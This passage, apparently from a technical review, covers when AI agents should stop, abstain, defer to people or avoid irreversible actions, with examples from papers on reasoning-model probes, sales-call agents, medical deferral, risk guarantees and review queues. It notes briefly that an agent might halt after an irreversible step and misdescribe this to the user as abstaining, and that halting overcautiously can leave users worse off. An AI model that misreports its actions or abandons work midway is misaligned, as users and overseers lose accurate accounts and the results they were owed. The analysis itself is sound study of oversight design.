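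Several rules produced more correct answers than the large model alone, but Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from this. The simulated large model is right 90% of the time however hard the question is, so it answers hard questions correctly more often than a real one would.

### Comparing the fallback with finishing

A simpler rule for stopping a language model partway is to compare the fallback with the completion value, which is what finishing is worth if there is no further chance to stop. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this rule for models that reason at length before answering. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and the fallback is worth a fixed amount *r*. The completion value is then the probability that the model will answer correctly if it finishes, and the model stops when this probability falls below *r*.

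Davidov and colleagues estimate that probability with a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations after each token. They train it on complete answers, labeling every position by whether the answer turned out to be correct. Each answer supplies hundreds of examples, which reduces the number of answers needed for training.

They compared the rule with three alternatives: a similar probe that looks only once, asking the model whether it can answer the question correctly, and fine-tuning the model to abstain. Each alternative decided either before the first token or at a fixed early position. On competition mathematics problems from OlympiadBench, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90% of problems, it was right on 64% of the rest under the new rule and 34% under the best alternative. The corresponding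 figures for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics were 43%, 91% and 75%.

These accuracies require abstaining on most problems. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 gets 16 right if it answers them all and about 6 right if it answers only 10. Abstaining that often is worthwhile only if the fallback for each unanswered problem is worth more than about 0.11 of a correct answer. That is plausible if a person or a stronger model takes over, but much less so if the user gets nothing. The rule also saves only 63–86% as many tokens as refusing at the start when the model abstains on 10% of problems, and 92–95% as many when it abstains on 90%.

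If the probabilities are accurate, the rule can never do worse than always finishing, because each time it stops it replaces a completion worth less than *r* with *r* itself. But it can do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed later position *k* and decides there. Davidov and colleagues bound the possible loss by what they call the expected recovery surplus:

E [ (1 if the rule stopped before *k*, otherwise 0) × max(completion value at *k* − *r*, 0) ]

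This surplus is the average amount by which abandoned answers would have recovered to exceed the fallback. In the earlier example of an agent that can run tests before it commits, the rule stops at once because the completion value, 0.45, is less than the fallback value, 0.50. Half the time the completion value would have recovered to 0.90, which is 0.40 above the fallback, so the surplus is ½ × 0.40 = 0.20, the same as the option value. The surplus is zero if a model never recovers from its mistakes, but reasoning models do sometimes correct their own.

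The objective in this analysis also leaves out the cost of tokens. If tokens are free and the value of the fallback does not shrink, waiting can't hurt, so the best rule for a given model is to write the whole answer and then decide. Stopping early is worthwhile only because writing takes time and money, which Shaikh's model includes as κ. The experiments compared only methods that decide early, so they don't measure how much accuracy a developer loses by not waiting for the full answer.

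### News from outside the model

Davidov and colleagues also prove that their rule is the best possible if the underlying model is optimal. This is compatible with the recovery surplus because optimality is a very strong assumption. When a model only writes text, its choice of tokens alone determines what comes next. From any point, some continuation earns the highest possible reward, and an optimal model always takes it. The completion value therefore stays the same from the first token to the last, and the rule either stops immediately or never stops.

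So the theorem covers only the case in which there is nothing to learn along the way. Because real models pick tokens partly at random and make mistakes, their completion value changes during an answer, and comparing it with the fallback can stop the answer too early.

Even an optimal model could not control what it learns from using tools, such as the result of a test, the contents of a file or a customer's answer to a question. The agent's completion value rises or falls with each result, so the option to stop later has value again.

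*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to decide when to stop gathering information, both in mathematics, where the model gains information only from its own reasoning, and in medical diagnosis, where it comes from a simulated patient's answers. The diagnosis training data consist of pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, the last question and answer raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and the label is to stop. In the other, a different last question leaves the chance below 30%, and the label is to continue. The contrast should teach the model to respond to the information rather than to features such as the length of the conversation.

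Liu and colleagues report better diagnoses and more efficient questioning than with other fine-tuning methods. In one variant they add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for stopping when the chance of success is at least 50% and for continuing when it is lower. That target does not account for what the next question could add. If the chance of success will stay at 40% whatever the patient says, the model is still rewarded for asking until it runs out of questions.

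*Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) comes closer to the full recursion with a method for ending sales calls. It uses 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications firm offered its mobile customers an electricity contract. Only 5.5% ended in a sale, and failed calls took up 82% of the time. The agent, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, monitors the call without speaking and decides at fixed moments whether the salesperson should hang up. If the agent waits, the salesperson loses time that could produce sales on other calls.

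There are far too many possible transcripts to solve the recursion directly. Manzoor and colleagues get around this in three steps:

1. For each recorded call, they work out the best time to quit in hindsight. For a failed call this is the first opportunity, and for a successful one it is never.
2. They train the language model to predict these decisions from the transcript so far.
3. They turn the model's probability of quitting into a decision by setting a threshold for each moment. They set the last threshold first and work backwards, so that each one allows for the chance to quit later.

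An agent can't use the best quitting time in hindsight as a stopping rule, because nobody on the call knows how it will end. A model trained on those times as labels learns how likely the call is to fail, and the thresholds in the third step account for the option value of waiting. The recordings can stand in for experiments because a silent listener does not change the conversation, so each one shows what would have followed if the agent had waited. However, a recording counts as a failure even when the salesperson gave up on a customer who might still have bought. The agent can therefore learn to quit earlier than people do, but not to persist where they gave up too soon.

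On 2,438 calls held back for testing, salespeople spent 128 hours and made 132 sales. An agent that could quit at 60 or 90 seconds saved 36% of the time and kept 128 of the sales (the paper also gives the figure as 130). A version that could also quit at 30 seconds saved 54% of the time and kept 110 sales, or 83%, according to the paper's breakdown by salesperson, although the abstract describes it as preserving nearly all sales.

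If salespeople used the 69 hours saved by the faster version to make new calls with the usual success rate, they would make about 70 more sales, for an overall gain of 37%. The faster version also outperformed classifiers built on the same language model that quit whenever a sale looked unlikely, without considering the time needed to continue or the chance to quit later.

The gain depends on customers being interchangeable. A firm with a long list of numbers to call can make up for a lost sale with another customer, but if an agent abandons a user's tax return, finishing someone else's doesn't help that user.

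### Deferring one step at a time

Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, consider an automated treatment policy that can let an expert make the current decision and then take control back. At each step their method compares deferring now with deferring one step later. The policy defers when

P( value of acting now < value of deferring now − *c* ) > τ,

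where *c* is the cost of one deferral and τ is a safety threshold. Both values assume that the method will also choose well between policy and expert at later steps. This separates it from the one-stage look-ahead rule, which assumes that the process ends after the next step. The probability reflects uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment. Joshi and colleagues estimate it by fitting many plausible models of the patient to past data and working backwards through each one.

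An artificial example with eight states shows why later consequences matter. State 6 carries a penalty of 5, and every other state carries a reward of 1. In states 2, 3 and 4, the automated policy makes bad choices that do no immediate harm but make state 6 more likely. The full method defers in those states, before the damage occurs. A version that uses only immediate rewards defers in state 6, too late to avoid the penalty.

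The next table shows each approach's average value, with how often it deferred in brackets. Higher values are better, and they don't include the penalty for deferring.

| Setting | Policy alone | Expert alone | Short-sighted deferral | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial example | −1.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 (100%) | 8.0 (51%) |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.8 (41%) | 36.9 (40%) |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 9.7 (53%) | 14.8 (34%) |
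| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 (34%) | 8.8 (46%) |

Looking ahead made almost no difference in the diabetes simulator, where the effects of a treatment appear quickly. It made a large difference for HIV, where the virus develops resistance over years. In the first HIV case, the full method's lead over the expert alone is within the margin of error, but the method needed the expert only about a third of the time. The experts were a simulated clinician and standard therapies, and the HIV figures are based on past records, so the results are weaker evidence of how the method would work with real doctors.

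Joshi and colleagues also tested two single-decision methods, one from Madras and colleagues and one from Mozannar and Sontag, by applying them at every step. In the first HIV case, both did worse than the automated policy with no deferral. A method that is sound for separate decisions can fail badly when each decision affects the next.

### When the agent's confidence is wrong

All of these rules depend on an estimate of success, and Shaikh argues that improving the estimate matters more than improving the rule. To test what happens when the agent is confidently wrong, part of the simulation assigns the signals of success to a growing share of the cases where the small model would fail. When this share rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent also handed over only 37% of cases, down from 47%, although it needed more help. No threshold can fix this, because the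 misleading cases look the same as the good ones.

Shaikh also proves a limit on how much bad estimates can cost. For an agent that uses the short-sighted threshold, the expected extra cost is at most

*L* × (average gap between the estimated and the true *b*).

An error in the belief *b* matters only if the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In the simulation's last step, the threshold is 0.75 and handing over costs 0.25. If the true value is 0.70 and the agent's estimate is 0.80, it finishes alone at an expected cost of 0.30. This is 0.05 more than handing over would have cost, a loss smaller than the 0.10 error in the estimate.

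The limit does not hold for other thresholds. If the threshold is 0.50, the estimate is 0.51 and the true belief is 0.49, the agent finishes at an expected loss of 0.51 when it could have handed over at a loss of 0.25. The gap of 0.02 between estimate and belief adds 0.26 to the expected loss. Before the last step, the optimal rule uses quite different thresholds from the short-sighted rule, so the limit doesn't cover it.

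The proof therefore does not establish that better estimates matter more than a better stopping rule. Even with accurate beliefs, replacing the short-sighted rule with the optimal one cut the total cost in the simulation by 23%. Which improvement helps more depends on how often an agent's signals are misleading.

Good calibration is not enough either. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 30% on the other half, and reports 60% for every task. Its reports are perfectly calibrated, since it succeeds 60% of the time overall, but it can't use them to decide which tasks to hand over. Shaikh recommends judging estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), which also penalises estimates that don't distinguish easier tasks from harder ones.

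Repeated checks also create a problem that a single decision does not have. An agent whose estimate is too high at one step carries on and can correct itself at the next, but one whose estimate is too low stops and never finds out. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 40 steps would end about a third of tasks that were going well, if the errors were independent. Averaging the evidence over several steps helps, provided the agent does not count the same evidence repeatedly, though when Shaikh made successive signals correlated and let the agent treat them as independent, the total cost rose only slightly, from 0.153 to 0.158.

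Some uses of the probe's estimates need only a good ranking. Davidov and colleagues choose the threshold that makes the model abstain on a given share of problems, so squaring every estimate would not change the model's decisions. An operator who instead sets the threshold from the value of the fallback needs accurate probabilities, and the probe's estimates were somewhat miscalibrated on every model and dataset.

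Shaikh also ran a small trial with real models, in which a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion. On 257 short Python problems, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. The large model solved only 54 of the 97 problems that the small one failed, so no handover rule could have solved more than 83.3% of the problems.

Two of the three predictions Shaikh published in advance were correct. First, stopping partway was more efficient than deciding after the full answer. It reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer tokens, although this figure counts tokens from the large and small models equally. Second, the estimates improved as the answer went on. The chance that they ranked a success above a failure rose from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 76% by the end. The simulation had assumed that every step is equally informative, which makes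 early stopping look safer than it was here.

The trial did not test the third prediction, that the method's advantage shrinks as calibration worsens. It also used a constant threshold, so it provides no evidence on whether the full recursion is worth the extra effort with real models.

An agent can also be too sure of its model of the world. When Joshi and colleagues used a single model of the patient instead of many plausible ones, the value in the first HIV case dropped from 14.8 to 9.3. The value hardly changed in the artificial example or the diabetes simulator, where the data left less uncertainty about how treatments work.

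Estimates that were accurate when a developer set the thresholds can also become outdated. Manzoor and colleagues applied their agent, without retraining, to a campaign six months later that sold a similar offer to customers of a cheaper brand. The version with three chances to quit still cut calling time by 48%, compared with 54% originally, but it kept only 68% of the sales, down from 83%. The expected gain, again assuming that salespeople spend the saved time on new calls, fell from 37% to 16%. A manager who tracked only the hours saved would have seen little change and would not have noticed the lost sales.

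## Limits on risk and on human attention

The rules so far need a price for everything the agent uses up, including a person's time. An operator often has a limit instead. A team may be able to review 20% of an agent's cases without knowing what one more review is worth. The agent's problem is then to

maximise E[payoff at stopping]

subject to E[amount used by then] ≤ limit,

where the amount used can be time, errors or calls on a person. Mathematicians call this optimal stopping with an expectation constraint, and Kennedy was the first to study it, in 1982. Christensen, Klein and Schultz (2024), in *On the time consistent solution to optimal stopping problems with expectation constraint*, note that a limit on the average is a natural choice when similar problems come up repeatedly. The agent can then spend longer on one task if it spends less on others.

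### Turning the limit into a price

Bayraktar and Yao (2017), in *Dynamic Programming Principles for Optimal Stopping with Expectation Constraint*, summarise Kennedy's method, which uses a Lagrange multiplier to remove the limit. The multiplier, λ, is a price that the agent pays for each unit it uses, so that it maximises

E[payoff] − λ × E[amount used].

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the payoff for each unit of risk or attention used gives an ordinary stopping problem. A higher penalty makes the agent use less, and the aim is to find the penalty at which the best rule uses exactly the limit. That rule also solves the original problem. Any other rule within the limit uses no more, so its total penalty is no larger. If its payoff were higher before the penalty, it would also be higher after it, and the first rule would not be the best at that penalty.

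Suppose escalating a case to a person gains 0.30 on 10% of cases, 0.10 on 30% and 0.02 on the remaining 60%, and the person can take 20% of cases. If the price is between 0.10 and 0.30, the agent escalates only the most valuable group and leaves half of the person's time unused. If it is a little below 0.10, the agent escalates 40% of cases, which is twice too many. At exactly 0.10, escalating a case from the middle group neither gains nor loses anything after the price, so the agent can escalate any share of that group. A third of it fills the person's time, and the average gain per case is

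0.10 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.04.

The agent has to choose that third at random, or by some feature that has nothing to do with the gain, such as taking every third case. A rule that treated all cases in a group alike could gain only 0.03 within the limit. (If the gains varied smoothly from case to case, ties would be rare and the agent would not need to randomise.)

The price λ is also the gain from one extra review, which is 0.10 until the person can take 40% of cases and 0.02 after that. If a review costs the operator 0.05, it is worth paying for enough reviews to cover 40% of cases and no more. In the earlier rule for deferring a single decision, λ replaces the cost of asking.

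A limit on average time can also change the form of a rule. Ankirchner and Klein (2020), in *Bayesian Sequential Testing with Expectation Constraints*, consider an agent that may accept one of two hypotheses only when it is, say, 95% sure. Wald's test would continue until the agent was that sure of one of them. If that takes too long on average, the agent must abandon some tests without a verdict. When the hypotheses start out equally likely and both verdicts are worth the same, one optimal rule is to give up if the probability of a particular hypothesis rises to a certain level and then falls back to 50%. If the average time allowed is 19% of what full tests would need, this level is about 55%, and 19% of tests reach a verdict. The agent would do equally well by running the full test on a random 19% of questions and skipping the rest.

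### When the plan no longer looks best

An agent that reconsiders an ordinary stopping problem partway through will find that its original rule is still the best. This may not be true when the rule has to meet a limit on average, a problem known as time inconsistency.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must keep its expected wheel damage to 5 or less. Its preferred tunnel has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks would cause damage of 10. A sensor reading then raises the chance of rocks to 80% and the expected damage to 8. The optimal plan is to go in anyway, because a good reading was equally likely and would have lowered the expected damage to 2, so the average across the two readings is still 5. But a rover that plans again after the bad reading, with the same limit of 5, will choose the other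 tunnel.

In a simplified version of the problem, the rover earns 12 if it follows the original plan to the end and 10 if it chooses the other tunnel from the start. It earns less than 10 if it sets out on the original plan and then re-plans.

Re-planning can also make an agent exceed its limit. Suppose an agent may spend 8 minutes per task on average. After 4 minutes it learns whether a task needs 4 more minutes or 16 more, which are equally likely. If all finished tasks are worth the same, the best plan is to finish every short task and a quarter of the long ones, which takes 4 + ½ × 4 + ½ × ¼ × 16 = 8 minutes on average. If the agent instead applies the 8-minute average afresh each time it finds that a task is long, it will finish half of the long tasks, and its average will rise to 10 minutes. Christensen and colleagues think agents are likely to do this in practice, because the plan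 requires the agent to abandon the current task to save time for others, and it prefers to abandon a later one.

Christensen and colleagues respond by treating the problem as a game between the agent's present and future selves. An equilibrium is a rule that the agent never has reason to depart from, provided it expects to follow the rule afterwards. The rule may depend only on the current state, and it must satisfy the time limit from every possible state, not just the initial one. Sometimes no equilibrium exists in which the agent definitely stops or definitely continues in each state, so they also allow states in which it stops at random at a certain rate. An equilibrium has to satisfy more conditions than the original plan, so it can't do better, but the agent has no reason to abandon it.

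Ho and colleagues instead apply the limit again at every step, so the damage so far plus the expected future damage can never exceed 5. The rover then does not need to randomise, and its best plan in the simplified version is the one that earns 10.

Both approaches give up some payoff. An agent can keep the original plan if it tracks its remaining allowance as part of the state, as in one of Bayraktar and Yao's recursions. In the example of the timed tasks, it would enter each long task with an average of 4 minutes left to use. Alternatively, the operator can tell the agent the price but not the limit. At a price of 1/16 of a finished task per minute, the agent is indifferent about finishing a long task, and re-planning does not change this. But the price is right only if the tasks take as long as expected. If the long tasks turn out to need 15 more minutes instead of 16, every one is worth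 finishing at that price, and the average rises to 13.5 minutes.

### Guarantees on the error rate

The limit may instead apply to selective risk, the error rate on the cases the agent handles itself. An operator has to choose the confidence threshold from a sample of past cases, and a threshold that keeps errors below 2% in the sample may not do so later. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, provide a guarantee for a network that is already trained. Their algorithm works as follows:

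1. Sort a fresh set of labelled examples by the network's confidence.
2. Pick a threshold and count the errors among the examples above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. If this rate is below the limit, try a lower threshold to answer more cases, and otherwise try a higher one. Repeat until the search has narrowed to a single threshold.

Trying more thresholds makes the algorithm more likely to be misled by chance, so step 3 becomes stricter as their number grows. The result is a threshold and an upper bound on its selective risk that holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. The confidence scores need not be accurate probabilities. If they rank cases badly, the bound is still valid but may be well above the limit the operator wanted.

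On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered everything. With a 1% limit on its error rate, it answered 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. However, with 13 trial thresholds and 99.9% certainty, a 1% limit requires a sample with at least 943 examples above the threshold, even if the network gets every one right.

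Choosing the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable in the sample can easily invalidate such a guarantee. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct a case in which this makes an earlier method for language models exceed its limit. As the threshold falls, the error rate in the sample can rise above the limit and dip below it again, and the search may settle on a dip that is due to chance. Their method starts from a threshold that is safe by some margin and restricts how far the search can go beyond that threshold. On three question-answering benchmarks, this let the model answer more questions than the safe threshold alone, but the gain was limited when the margin was small.

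Wang and colleagues also promise something weaker than Geifman and El-Yaniv. They limit the error rate averaged over all the samples a developer might have drawn, so a threshold set from one sample can still give an error rate above the limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee applies to the threshold the developer actually has, unless the sample is among the 0.1% that are misleading.

A strict limit may also force a model to abstain often. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that a model with average risk μ must abstain on at least (μ − limit)/(1 − limit) of cases. For the agent in the earlier table, which is wrong on 11.5% of its 1,000 questions, a 2% limit gives a minimum of 9.7%. The agent has to abstain on about 44% because it can't identify exactly which of its answers are wrong.

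All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the sample. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a single overall limit when the mix of question groups shifts moderately. In 47% of trials, the error rate in at least one group exceeded the limit. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) addresses change over time by checking a random sample of recent cases during deployment, with a bound that stays valid however often the operator looks at it. This requires labeling cases for as long as the system is in use. The system itself must also stay the same. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) certifies a system for checking mathematical answers only if every step stays fixed, from generating candidate answers to searching for proofs, so a developer who changes the model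 needs a new certificate.

### Limiting missed help

An operator can also limit how often the agent fails to ask for help that it needed. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, minimise the share of cases in which an agent asks for support, which can come from a person or a tool, subject to

P(agent does not ask | support would have improved the result) ≤ ε.

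They prove that the agent should ask for support whenever the probability that it would help is above a threshold, and may have to choose at random whether to ask when the probability equals the threshold. Every request is equally burdensome and counts towards the target in proportion to its chance of helping, so the agent should prioritize the requests most likely to help.

A stricter limit on missed cases can require an agent to ask for support much more often. Suppose support would help in 80% of cases in one group, 30% in a second and 5% in a third, and the groups make up 10%, 20% and 70% of all cases. To miss no more than 20% of the cases where support would help, the agent has to ask in every case in the first two groups, which is 30% of all cases. To miss no more than 10%, it must also ask in half of the third group, which raises the total to 65%.

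In practice, the agent does not know these probabilities, and it finds out whether support would have helped only if it asks. Kiyani and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that learns as it goes:

1. Give the case a score for how likely support is to help.
2. Ask if the score reaches the current threshold. If it does not, ask anyway with a small probability.
3. If support helped on a case above the threshold, raise the threshold slightly. If it helped on a case below the threshold, lower the threshold by much more.

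With a target of 10% and a 10% chance of asking about low-scoring cases, the step down is 80 times the step up. The step down is so large partly because the agent discovers only about one in ten missed cases. The algorithm also uses the feedback to improve the score.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the share of missed cases stays close to the target in the long run, whatever order the cases come in and however poor the score is, though a poor score leads to more requests. But the bound tightens slowly. With the same 10% chance of asking, it still allows a miss rate about 20 percentage points above the target (at 95% confidence) after 10,000 cases in which support would have helped.

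The experiments, which covered medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and competition mathematics, are more encouraging. Kiyani and colleagues first let each of three language models from 2024 and 2025 decide for itself when to ask, then used the resulting miss rate as the algorithm's target. With a score learned from a numerical representation of the task, the algorithm reached that target with fewer requests than the model had made in all 12 combinations of task and model. Scores based only on the model's stated confidence were unreliable and sometimes led to many more requests than the model made on its own. The help came from the datasets, a database engine and a stronger reasoner, so the results do not show how well the method works with real people.

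On three of the four tasks, support counted as helpful only if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. This measure ignores right answers that support turns wrong. A reviewer who corrects 10% of an agent's answers and turns another 10% from right to wrong would seem worth asking, although asking would not change overall accuracy.

### When people have a queue

The number of escalations can vary from day to day even when its average is limited. An agent that handles 100 independent cases a day and escalates 20% of its cases on average will escalate more than 24 on about 13% of days. If reviewers can handle only 24 a day, the extra cases have to wait, and they delay later ones.

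*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social media. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms typically keep posts with low estimated harm, remove those with high estimated harm, and send the rest to reviewers. If the thresholds are fixed, posts awaiting review pile up at busy times, and at quiet times reviewers aren't sent posts they could have checked.

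Average harm is also a poor guide to which posts need a review. Suppose every post of one type causes 1 unit of harm. The platform should remove them all, and a review adds nothing. Posts of another type cause 20 units of harm half the time and 10 units of benefit the other half. Their average harm is 5, so the case for removal looks clearer, but a review gains an average of 5 units per post compared with removing them all, because the platform can keep the good ones.

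Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to review if the expected loss from relying on the AI, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. This threshold rises when reviewers fall behind and drops when they catch up, so nobody has to calculate in advance how scarce their attention will be. Compared with a benchmark that has the same reviewers, the rule's extra loss grows at most with the square root of how long posts stay in view, while the extra loss of a platform that relies only on AI or only on people can grow in direct proportion to that time.

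In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) directly calculate the cost of deferring a question for a language model backed by experts. This cost is the fee for the review plus the increase in all future costs from a longer queue. The model should defer when its expected loss from answering exceeds this cost. In their experiments, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. The table applies their formula to the last question of a run, after which no more arrive.

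| Questions already waiting | Cost of deferring | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

A rule that ignored the queue would use a 75% threshold throughout. Earlier in a run, each decision's effect on later questions also counts.

The model's chance of being right has to be estimated from the experts' answers, which arrive late and only for deferred questions. If the estimate for one type of question is too high early on, the model may stop deferring those questions, and then no more answers arrive to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the answers so far, so more questions are deferred until enough answers have come in.

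They tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, asking the model each question 20 times and measuring how often its answers agreed. On the medical questions, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A rule that treated the rate of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning method on those questions, though it was competitive on mathematics. They assume that experts are always right, however long the queue. If tired reviewers make more mistakes, the agent should escalate even less when they are busy.

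### A single catastrophic case

A limit on average risk does not bound the harm from any one case. A 1% limit on selective risk allows 100 errors in 10,000 actions, and a deleted customer database counts as one error, the same as a misspelt name.

Weighting errors by their harm helps only if the operator knows how likely the worst ones are. Suppose the limit is an average loss of 1 per action, and an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 5,000. Its expected loss is 0.5, so the agent is allowed to take it. But 10,000 trials without such a loss would still be consistent with a chance of 3 in 10,000, which would make the expected loss 1.5 and put the action over the limit.

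*Optimal Stopping with a Probabilistic Constraint* limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold. This makes large losses rare, but it treats a loss just over the threshold the same as one a thousand times larger. An operator could instead forbid any chance of exceeding the threshold. Ho and colleagues consider such worst-case limits too conservative when the agent is uncertain about its situation, since an agent that can never be sure a command is safe would have to refuse every command. Some requirements, such as obeying a shutdown request, can apply in every case without this problem, because the agent does not need to predict the harm to follow them. For other actions whose harm cannot be offset by good average results, the agent has to weigh what it would lose by being unable to undo them.

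## Irreversible actions and unknown dangers

The agent in the earlier example could run tests before committing itself, and those tests left every choice open. But many actions, such as deleting a file, sending an email or cancelling a booking, take away some of an agent's choices and change what it will get if it stops later.

### Quasi-option value

Economists first studied this problem in land development. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed the decision to develop a natural area when development is permanent and its consequences are uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Both found that leaving the land alone has an extra value, because the owner may learn more and can still develop it later. This is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying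 an irreversible commitment.

Suppose a user has booked a flight worth 60 to them and asks an agent to find a better one. A flight worth 100 is available half the time, and the airline will not restore a cancelled booking. The agent can

- cancel first and then look, which is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50
- do nothing, which is worth 60
- check first, at a cost of 2, and cancel only if the better flight is available, which is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 − 2 = 78.

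Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting when the decision maker will learn something, minus the value of waiting when it will learn nothing. If the check were free, waiting would be worth 80. An agent that waited but learned nothing would keep the old flight, worth 60. The quasi-option value is therefore 20.

An irreversible action can be a mistake even if it beats doing nothing on average. If the better flight were worth 140, cancelling first would be worth 70, which is more than the 60 from never cancelling, but checking first would be worth 98. Traeger's rule is to act now only if the advantage over never acting exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to act later without learning anything. Here the advantage is 10, the quasi-option value is 100 − 70 = 30, and being able to cancel later without learning anything is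 worth 70 − 60 = 10. The last two add up to 40, which is more than the advantage of 10, so the agent should wait.

Option value, as used for the agent with the tests, is a slightly different quantity, the gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment. The two quantities are equal in both versions of the flight example, but they differ when delay lowers the value of an outcome. If waiting lowers the value of the better flight from 140 to 130, learning is still worth 30 to an agent that waits, but waiting as a whole is worth only 95 − 70 = 25 more than cancelling at once.

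The argument for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not development goes ahead. An agent usually has to seek it out. If the agent can find out whether a supplier will accept an offer only by sending it, the agent learns nothing by waiting, and waiting has no quasi-option value.

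### When stopping halfway is the worst choice

Before the agent cancels the old flight, its fallback is worth 60. Afterwards the fallback is worth nothing. The recursion for the best stopping rule therefore needs a state *s* that records what the agent has done as well as what it has observed:

U(*s*) = max { Z(*s*), max over actions *a* of E[ U(*s*′) | *s*, *a* ] }

Here Z(*s*) is the fallback value in state *s*, and *s*′ is the state that follows the action.

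An agent that cancels, becomes unsure and halts leaves the user with 0. Never starting would have given 60, and carrying on would have given 50 on average. "When in doubt, halt" is safe advice only while the fallback is intact. (An agent that cancels the ticket and then declines to go further has not abstained in any useful sense, whatever it tells the user.)

The confidence the agent needs also changes. Suppose it has found a flight with a 40% chance of suiting the user, worth 100 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. While the old booking exists, switching is worthwhile only above 60% confidence, so the agent should keep that booking. Once the old booking is gone, a 40% chance is better than no flight, and an agent that still required 60% would leave the user without one. Asking the user may be better still, but only if the answer comes before the seat sells.

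An agent should still sometimes stop partway through a task. If it has wrongly deleted half of a folder, continuing would destroy the other half. It should compare halting with continuing from its current state, and ignore what it has already lost.

The order of steps matters too. Suppose the check succeeds, but there is a 10% chance that the better seat will sell before the agent can book it. Cancelling the old flight first is worth 90. Booking first, and cancelling only once the new flight is confirmed, is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96. *Do Not Restart* (2026), which studies how one model can take over a half-finished task from another, describes the same hazard, in which an agent working step by step can put its environment into an unrecoverable state before it finds out that later steps lack what they need. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit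 which corrections remain possible, so its possible harm includes everything that follows from it.

### Undoing an action

An agent that can undo its last step can recover the fallback it had before. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent's beliefs can always be rolled back by removing text from its context, but its effects on the world can be only partly undone. The paper rates each task by a reversibility ratio, which depends on the tools involved and is known before work begins.

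Evidence from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, suggests that a rating made in advance can be wrong by the time it is needed. They sort tool calls into five classes, from those that change nothing to those, such as disclosing information to outsiders, that nobody can take back. Exact restoration has three requirements:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The agent can write that state back without another person's help.
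3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Even then, restoring an earlier state can do harm. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy also erased whatever a colleague had written since. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created made the database look as it had before, but also deleted a row someone else had added to the table.

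Assigning the classes involves judgment. When Sufi reviewed a sample of tools with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of Sufi's ratings were stricter. Asking for approval by class did not reduce interruptions. On 1,209 recorded harmless runs, a guard based on the classes would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes. The guard did better on recorded attacks. It would have asked before the harmful action in all 29 traceable cases, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All of that gain came from treating web access as a possible leak.

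### Stopping in the road

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some cars stopped and blocked traffic, and raised the possibility that hundreds could do the same during an earthquake, flood or fire.

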